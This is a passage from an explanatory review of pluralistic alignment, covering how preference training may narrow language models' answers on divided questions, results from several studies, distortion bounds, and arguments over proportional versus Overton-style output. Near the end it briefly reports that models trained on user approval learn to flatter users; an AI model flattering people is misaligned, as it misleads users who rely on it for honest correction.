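The corrected results are suspiciously similar. On the World Values Survey without demographic information, nine of the 15 main results, across four different models, were exactly 80.3. This suggests that the regression often returned the same distribution regardless of the model's answer, which would also explain why one to ten example distributions could be enough. The method corrects a researcher's estimate without changing the model's weights.

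Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, further trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, using a loss with the same form as the one that fits a reward model, but applied directly to the model's own probabilities. If 60% of people choose answer A and 40% choose B, this loss is lowest when the model gives A 60% of the time.

Even a very small model can learn to match the distribution of people's answers more closely. After training on 70% of OpinionQA, the model's average Wasserstein distance from human answers was 0.13 on questions it had not seen, compared with 0.22 for the original model and 0.17 for the original model with one temperature applied to all questions. Training on a single topic usually improved the match on other topics too. For example, training on questions about politics improved the match on trust in institutions.

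Open-ended questions were harder to match. Jo used questions from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a prompt such as naming something to read besides books. Jo trained the model on a tenth of 8,714 questions, then generated 100 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. On unseen questions, the total variation fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. None of the model's answers matched any of the people's on 30% of these questions before training, and still on 20% after it.

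Training also made the OpinionQA version worse at a general-knowledge test with lettered options. The *Family Feud* version got better at the test but often stopped a joke before the punchline. More important for representation, Jo saw no discernible change in the OpinionQA version's free-form replies, including those about the death penalty and universal healthcare. The model had learned to spread its probability over letters, but this apparently did not carry over to its prose.

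### Which part of training causes the skew

A finished model can lean too far towards one answer for reasons unrelated to the reward objective. Its pretraining text or supervised fine-tuning examples may lean that way, and refusal training can remove some answers. The labellers may also differ from the public. If they split 90–10 on a question that splits the public 60–40, a model that answers 90–10 matches its labellers exactly but not the public.

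Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's feedback-trained models moved towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. These groups resemble the contractors described in the InstructGPT paper, though the researchers caution that OpenAI's commercial models were trained with other labellers and data. Chua and colleagues cite newer work by Ali and co-authors, who found that labellers' demographics, the treatment of disagreement, the rating scale and the optimization method can each change a model's behaviour.

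Comparing a model's answers to the same questions before and after post-training controls for the text it was pretrained on. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) made this comparison with two sets of survey questions. Almost every model's answers were closer to people's answers, by Jensen–Shannon distance, before post-training than after.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 pairs of base and post-trained models on questions from 20 datasets. A model scores 0 if it spreads its probability evenly across the options and 100 if it perfectly matches the distribution of human answers. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but lowered it where they were most divided. The effect turned negative when the entropy of the human answers reached about 80% of its maximum. For two options, that is a 76–24 split, so a question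 that divides people 60–40 falls in the range where post-training lowered the score.

Amplification would produce this pattern, but two features of the study could also produce it. First, Hu and colleagues measured the original models' answers using token probabilities and the post-trained models' answers using stated percentages, so the method changed along with the training. Second, the original models scored at most 16 overall. If their answers were close to even guesses, they would still do well on questions where people are evenly divided, because an even guess is nearly correct there.

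A model's answers can become more alike without favoring one side. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared Llama 2 before and after post-training on contested yes-or-no questions, using five written answers per question from each version. The original model mostly argued for yes or no. The chat version more often presented both sides, and its five answers resembled each other more. A multiple-choice test would make the chat version choose one option, so it might show a collapse toward one side that doesn't appear in the written answers.

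All these comparisons treat post-training as one step. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined its stages separately. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of three to eight billion parameters, pausing regularly to collect five answers to each of 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

Bhatia and colleagues found that most of the change in models' stances came from supervised fine-tuning. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. About 72% of the relevant conversations were neutral. Later preference training on two standard datasets had a much smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues call this drift minimal, although the probability of a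 supportive answer on climate change still rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They attribute the small changes to the data, in which the winning and losing answers usually took the same stance and differed in style.

The test used 9,453 pairs, each with one supporting and one opposing answer, and the same side won every time. With votes this one-sided, the ideal policy would almost always take the winning side at any commonly used β. With PPO, the 3-billion-parameter Llama barely moved. Its support on immigration changed by 0 points when supporting answers won and by −2 when opposing answers won. With DPO, support rose by 53 points when supporting answers won, but the model moved only part of the way toward opposition when opposing answers won.

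These results are evidence against treating the 98–2 prediction as a forecast for any particular model, because a real training run can end far from its ideal policy. Bhatia and colleagues also report that a larger β allowed bigger shifts under DPO, although the ideal solution implies smaller ones.

In other experiments, models did move in the predicted direction. In the survey experiment by Yao and colleagues, DPO left the model much further from the population than supervised fine-tuning had. In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained four small models in English and Chinese, and in all eight cases the DPO version's text was less like human text than the fine-tuned version's. However, they measured style rather than opinions.

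The evidence that post-training as a whole narrows models' answers is fairly strong. Much less of it isolates the effect of the reward objective, and the best study comparing training stages attributes more of the narrowing to supervised fine-tuning.

### What a decisive test would hold fixed

According to the formula for the ideal policy, preference training should change the log-odds of A over B by the reward gap divided by β. None of the other causes implies this. At β = 0.1, the change is 0 if labellers split 50–50, 4.1 if they split 60–40 in favour of A, and 13.9 if they split 80–20. Any leaning from earlier training is already in the starting log-odds, so it doesn't affect the change.

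An experiment would vary only the vote share and β. Every run would start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same prompts, answer texts, amount of training and reading method. The model would have to be compared with the opinions of the same people whose votes trained it. Refusals and "both sides" answers would count as separate answers, since dropping them changes the odds. The experimenter would swap which side has the majority in half the questions, so that a general drift towards one political camp could not be mistaken for amplification.

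The most informative control would be supervised fine-tuning on the same texts, with A as the example answer 60% of the time. If that model gives A about 60% of the time and the preference-trained model gives it 98% of the time, the training objective is responsible for the difference. If both models give A 98% of the time, something other than the objective is responsible. A first attempt could use the pairs that Bhatia and colleagues built and reverse 40% of the labels.

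## Whether a model should answer in proportion to preferences

Suppose a 60–40 split reflects disagreement rather than noise, and every user wants either A or B. A model that always gives A suits 60% of users. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time suits 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% on average. Proportional output leaves more people with an answer they don't want, and anyone who defends it has to explain why that is acceptable.

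### Three goals called pluralism

Taylor Sorensen and co-authors, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, separate three goals that researchers often run together:

- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. The survey comparisons measured this.
- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers together, usually in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.
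- Steerable pluralism means faithfully taking on a particular perspective or value when the user or developer specifies it.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change, a distributional model argues for the three positions in those proportions. An Overton model describes all three to everyone. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, works out what that priority implies.

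Success at one goal is not evidence of success at another. In Wu and Bodhwani's survey, 29 papers stated both a goal and the people whose preferences defined it. Some papers were counted more than once, so the totals were 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and only four for Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization to individuals as separate from all three. A model could predict every user's taste correctly and never tell any of them that other people disagree.

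### Counting the users who get a suitable answer

If a model gives A with probability q, a share 0.4 + 0.2q of users get the answer they prefer. This share rises with q, so no mixture can beat always giving A as long as each user sees one answer.

The ranking changes when users see several answers and need only one that suits them. If the 60–40 policy draws two answers independently, 0.6 · 0.4² = 9.6% of users want A but see only B, and 0.4 · 0.6² = 14.4% want B but see only A. The other 76% find a suitable answer.

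| Answers drawn | Always A | 98.3% A (β = 0.1, even reference) | 60–40 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 59.7% | 52% |
| 2 | 60% | 61% | 76% |
| 3 | 60% | 62% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 66% | 99.8% |

Asking a collapsed model again therefore gains almost nothing. With two draws and two possible answers, the 60–40 policy is the best mixture. With more draws, the best mixture is closer to 50–50, with A given 55% of the time for three draws and 51% for ten.

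Independent draws are an inefficient way to cover two views, though, because one answer of each kind is enough to serve everybody. An Overton response presents both views in one text, but it takes longer to read, and somebody has to decide which views to include. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, gathered comments from several models tuned to different communities and had another model summarize them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to cover the perspectives itself.

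### What several answers can guarantee

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) compare a model that gives k answers with a rival that gives one. The model wins with a user if that user finds at least one of its answers as good as the rival's. Cai and Zheng prove that, whatever users' preferences are, there is a policy that wins with at least k/(k + 1) of users against every rival when its k answers are sampled independently. This minimum is a half for one answer, two thirds for two and ten elevenths for ten.

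The proof uses a game with k + 1 players:

1. Each player gives one answer, and its payoff is the share of users who strictly prefer that answer to all k others.
2. The game treats every player alike, so it has an equilibrium in which they all use the same policy π*.
3. At this equilibrium, all the players have the same chance of winning. These k + 1 chances cannot add up to more than 1, so each is at most 1/(k + 1).
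4. No player can gain by switching to another policy. So no rival can beat k draws from π* with more than 1/(k + 1) of users.

No method can guarantee that users will prefer one of a model's k answers to a rival answer more than about k/(k + 1) of the time. Suppose people rank a huge number of answers in completely random orders. If the rival is chosen at random, each of the k + 1 answers is equally likely to be a given user's favourite, so the rival wins about 1/(k + 1) of the time.

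The guarantee protects large enough minorities. If a policy draws k answers and more than 1/(k + 1) of people share a first choice, the policy must sometimes produce that choice. Otherwise, a rival could always give it and win with everyone in that group. With two answers, this protects any group larger than a third, and with ten, it protects a group of 10%. Nash learning doesn't protect minorities this way. If 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B, it always gives A, so it wins with only 51% of users against a rival that gives B, however many answers it draws.

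But π* is not proportional. For the 60–40 vote, it satisfies 0.6 · π*(B)^k = 0.4 · π*(A)^k, which puts A at 55% for k = 2 and 51% for k = 10. The theorem therefore supports keeping the minority's answer, but not giving it a 40% share. It also assumes that users see all k answers. If a user sees only one answer from a policy built for ten, the guarantee falls to one in eleven.

Cai and Zheng acknowledge that people may not want to read many answers and that software that chooses for them will make mistakes. They have not tested the method on language models.

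### Adapting to the user

A model that knows what each user wants can give each of them a single answer that suits them. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give the simplest case, in which two equally common types of user each value only their own answer. A policy that recognizes the types suits every user, whereas any fixed policy suits half of them.

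If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, a model that guesses which answer each user wants must be right more than 60% of the time to satisfy more users than one that always gives A. Guessing from age or nationality can also repeat the original problem within a group. If 80% of a group want A and the model gives A to every member, the other 20% never get B. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns of stereotyping for this reason. The model can avoid guessing by asking the user. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) fit rewards to new users from a few questions, without knowing who cast the original votes. They did this in simulated driving and robotics tasks, not in language.

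Developers may also have reasons not to serve their users, as when a drug manufacturer sponsors a system that recommends treatments. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a market of such providers. If, for each user, some mix of the providers' interests approximates the user's own, competition between personalized models gives every user roughly what they would get from a fully loyal model with the information all providers share. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, the market can settle where no model is informative, because a provider may withhold a fact from everyone if it dislikes what some users would do with it.

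Halpern and colleagues, however, report the worry that personalization narrows what people read and reinforces what they already think. An Overton response instead shows users views they don't hold.

### A mild majority against an intense minority

Counting suitable answers treats every preference as equally strong. Suppose the 60% who prefer A value it at 1 and B at 0.8, while the 40% who prefer B value it at 1 and A at 0. Always giving B, the minority's choice, then has the highest average value, at 0.88. Always giving A averages 0.6, and giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time averages 0.71.

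As in the Pell Grant example, votes may not show how much people care. If people always vote for the option they prefer, however slightly, either side of a 60–40 vote might barely care about the result. Social choice theorists measure the risk by distortion, which is the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the chosen policy, in the worst case that fits the votes. A distortion of 1 means that the chosen policy achieves the best possible average utility even in that worst case.

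If only B's supporters care, always giving A produces almost no value, so its distortion has no upper limit. The 60–40 policy gives B 40% of the time, so its distortion is at most 1/0.4 = 2.5. An even split has a distortion of at most 2. Not knowing how strongly people care is a good reason to mix answers, but by itself it favours 50–50 over 60–40.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies a more favorable case, in which each person's choices are partly random. Each person has utilities u between 0 and 1 and picks A over B with probability σ(η · (u(A) − u(B))). (The paper writes β for η, but this is not the KL coefficient.) A person's choices are almost random when the preference is weak and become more consistent as it gets stronger, so the votes contain some information about intensity. They reflect intensity imperfectly because the logistic curve flattens out,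 so a utility gap of 1 moves a person's choice probability by less than ten times as much as a gap of 0.1.

Take η = 5 and many answers. One fifth of people value a special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other four fifths value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50–50, so nothing in the votes identifies the special answer. Yet its average utility is 0.2, against 0.08 for the rest. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

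(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This limit is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.5 for η = 5 and 5.0 for η = 10. Nash learning achieves it exactly. RLHF does worse. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the limit.

With a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in η. Suppose η = 10 and nearly all comparisons among three answers, a, b and c, involve c. Almost everyone values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. Two people in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but the minority's votes give b slightly more wins against c than a gets, so the fitted reward ranks b above a. If the reference model almost never gives c, the constraint limits the policy to a and b, and the policy picks b. The average utility is 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b, so the distortion is about 500.

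Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in 2026, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, that such disasters come from a mismatch between the answers being compared and the answers the reference model produces. In the example, c dominates the comparisons, but the reference model rarely produces it. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference model. For RLHF with capped rewards, the worst-case distortion in a representative setting is roughly proportional to η · B. If the two distributions match, it is proportional to η, the best possible rate. The paper's lay summary calls the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second result is better read as a refinement of the first than as a refutation.

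A developer can limit the mismatch by collecting votes on the reference model's own answers. Reusing votes on another model's answers makes a mismatch harder to rule out.

Distortion concerns the average over everyone, so it doesn't settle what a minority is owed. Nash learning has the lowest possible worst-case distortion, yet it still gives A every time after a 60–40 vote for A. Brodkey and colleagues therefore measure distortion separately for each group. Their algorithm gives the best possible guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. But if what the model can observe about its users is unrelated to their preferences, adapting to groups cannot improve the worst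 case.

### Arguments for proportional output

One defence of proportional output appeals to fairness:

1. Every user has an equal claim to an answer that suits them.
2. One answer cannot satisfy both camps.
3. When people have equal claims to something they cannot share, each should get an equal chance of it.

Random dictatorship meets the third condition and gives A with probability 60%. Philosophers have defended such lotteries for cases like a rescue boat that can reach only one of two groups. Maximizing Nash welfare, which Halpern and colleagues define as the product of people's utilities, leads to the same policy. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A and the model gives A with probability q. If each person's utility is the chance of getting the answer they want, the product is q⁶⁰ · (1 − q)⁴⁰, which is highest at q = 0.6 and zero if the model always gives A.

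The second premise is weak because a text can contain two views, unlike a rescue boat, which can't be in two places. Drawing an answer separately for each user also needlessly gives many users the answer they don't want. Under the 60–40 policy, 24% of users want A and get B, while another 24% want B and get A, so they would all be better off if they swapped answers. A lottery seems fair here only if there is no way to find out what users want and there is room for only one answer.

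The second argument concerns small changes in opinion:

1. Vote shares are estimates, and opinion moves.
2. Under reward maximization, the answer flips completely when a share crosses 50%.
3. What millions of people read should not turn on a few votes.

If a public favours A by 51–49, a random sample of 100 voters will have a majority for B about 38% of the time. A policy that always gives the sample's majority answer would then switch to B, while a proportional policy would usually move by only a few points. But many other policies also change gradually. With β = 0.5 and an even reference, moving the vote from 50–50 to 51–49 moves the policy only to 52–48. Choosing the less popular answer also matters little when support is almost equal, since at 51–49 it suits 49% of users instead of 51%. Sampling error is therefore a reason to avoid very small values of β, but not a reason to prefer proportional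 output to other gradual policies.

The effect of scale gives a stronger reason to keep minority answers:

1. People who ask different human advisers hear different views.
2. If they all ask one model, they hear whatever that model tends to give.
3. People partly adopt the views they hear.
4. A society loses something when a reasonable minority view disappears.

Suppose 40% of people support B over A, and each year a tenth of people adopt the view the model gives them. If the model always answers A, support for B falls to 14% in ten years. If it gives each answer in proportion to current opinion, support for B stays at 40% on average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* cites evidence that language models' advice affects users' judgments, and that unfairness increases when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. Halpern and colleagues note that drawing from a mixture of policies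 preserves diversity over repeated use.

The size of the effect depends on how many people use the same model and how much they defer to it, and the invented 10% figure measures neither. Proportional output also preserves current opinions, including those that better arguments would have changed. An Overton response includes B every time, so whether a user sees it doesn't depend on chance.

### Arguments against preference shares as the target

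Popularity is the wrong standard for questions of fact. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites surveys in which the typical respondent in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. A model that answered as those respondents did would usually be wrong.

Xiao and colleagues propose matching preferences only where no answer is correct. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* similarly distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. It defines an answer as correct if people can verify it conclusively or if an overwhelming majority across backgrounds accepts it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. This last criterion is too broad, because it would admit a popular misconception unless a developer filtered it out.

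Some preferences are harmful even though no fact refutes them. If 5% of a population favour violence against a group, a proportional model endorses it in one reply out of 20. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges this limitation and suggests first restricting the output to reasonable answers. If 60% of people prefer answer A, 35% prefer B and 5% prefer the harmful answer, removing the harmful answer leaves A at 63% and B at 37%.

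Kazeev and Phan think researchers treat this restriction as secondary when it should come first. They want developers to train models for competence within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow pluralism only inside those limits. Where bribery is normal, for instance, a model should not help people arrange bribes just because most of them want it to. Defenders of proportional output can accept such limits, but they then need a basis other than vote shares for deciding what to exclude, and that decision settles much of the moral question.

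Someone must also choose which population's preferences to use. Suppose people in one country favour A by 60–40, while people in another country, four times as large, favour B by 70–30. Pooling the two countries puts support for A at 36%, so the first country's majority view becomes a minority view.

Matching the pooled distribution can also hide errors about every group in it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses A 80% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time, but a model asked to represent each group reverses the two figures. The pooled result is 50–50 for both the people and the model, so the total variation distance is zero, although it is 0.6 within each group. Using smaller groups exposes such errors but leaves fewer respondents in each. Majority rule also depends on the choice of population, but it requires knowing only which side is larger,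 not the exact share.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often while answering the question, and that these preferences change with context and can be incomplete. A person may be unable to rank two answers that serve different values, but a forced choice makes them pick one anyway. Annotators may also be judging whether an answer meets a particular norm, such as harmlessness, while developers treat that judgment as what the annotator wants all things considered. Combining these choices may not show what is good for people or acceptable to them.

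Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a model with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on. Different systems would follow different standards, so a medical assistant and a debating partner could treat the same 60–40 split in preferences differently, and neither would have to give its answers in those proportions.

People disagree about standards too, so their judgments still have to be combined somehow. Halpern and colleagues make this point about written constitutions for models, which result from aggregating preferences over principles. Kazeev and Phan add that when people with harmful values negotiate, they may endorse those values. Under the proposal, though, people vote on how an assistant should handle a divided question rather than on the question itself, and people on opposite sides might agree on that.

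### Which goal fits which use

Simulating opinion is the clearest case for matching a population's preferences. Liu and colleagues mention researchers who use models to test a survey before giving it to people. If the public splits 60–40 in favor of answer A but 98% of the simulated respondents choose it, the test has failed, even though it identified the majority's answer. But the model itself doesn't have to answer in proportion. A researcher can ask it for percentages and use ordinary software to generate respondents in those proportions, provided the percentages are accurate.

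For advice on a contested question, an Overton response usually fits better, because the person asking gains little from getting one side at random. The response should indicate how much support or evidence each view has, or it will make a fringe position look like half of a debate. When the advice depends on the user's aims, the model can ask about them and adapt. It should adapt to values and circumstances, not to mistaken beliefs. Kazeev and Phan point out that people reward agreement more reliably than correction, so a model trained on users' approval learns to flatter them.

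In creative writing, an unexpected answer does little harm, and users can ask again. Someone who requests ten story ideas is better served by ten different ones than by a sample in which six follow the most popular plot. Across many users, sampling also stops everyone from getting the same story. It is less clear whether the proportions should match readers' tastes or give unusual ideas more than their share. Once a writer knows what they want, it matters that they can steer the model toward it.

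A model should give the correct answer to a factual question every time. If the evidence makes A 60% likely and B 40% likely, always answering A will be right more often than sampling answers in those proportions. Since a bare answer hides the uncertainty in both cases, the model can instead say that A is more likely and give the probabilities.
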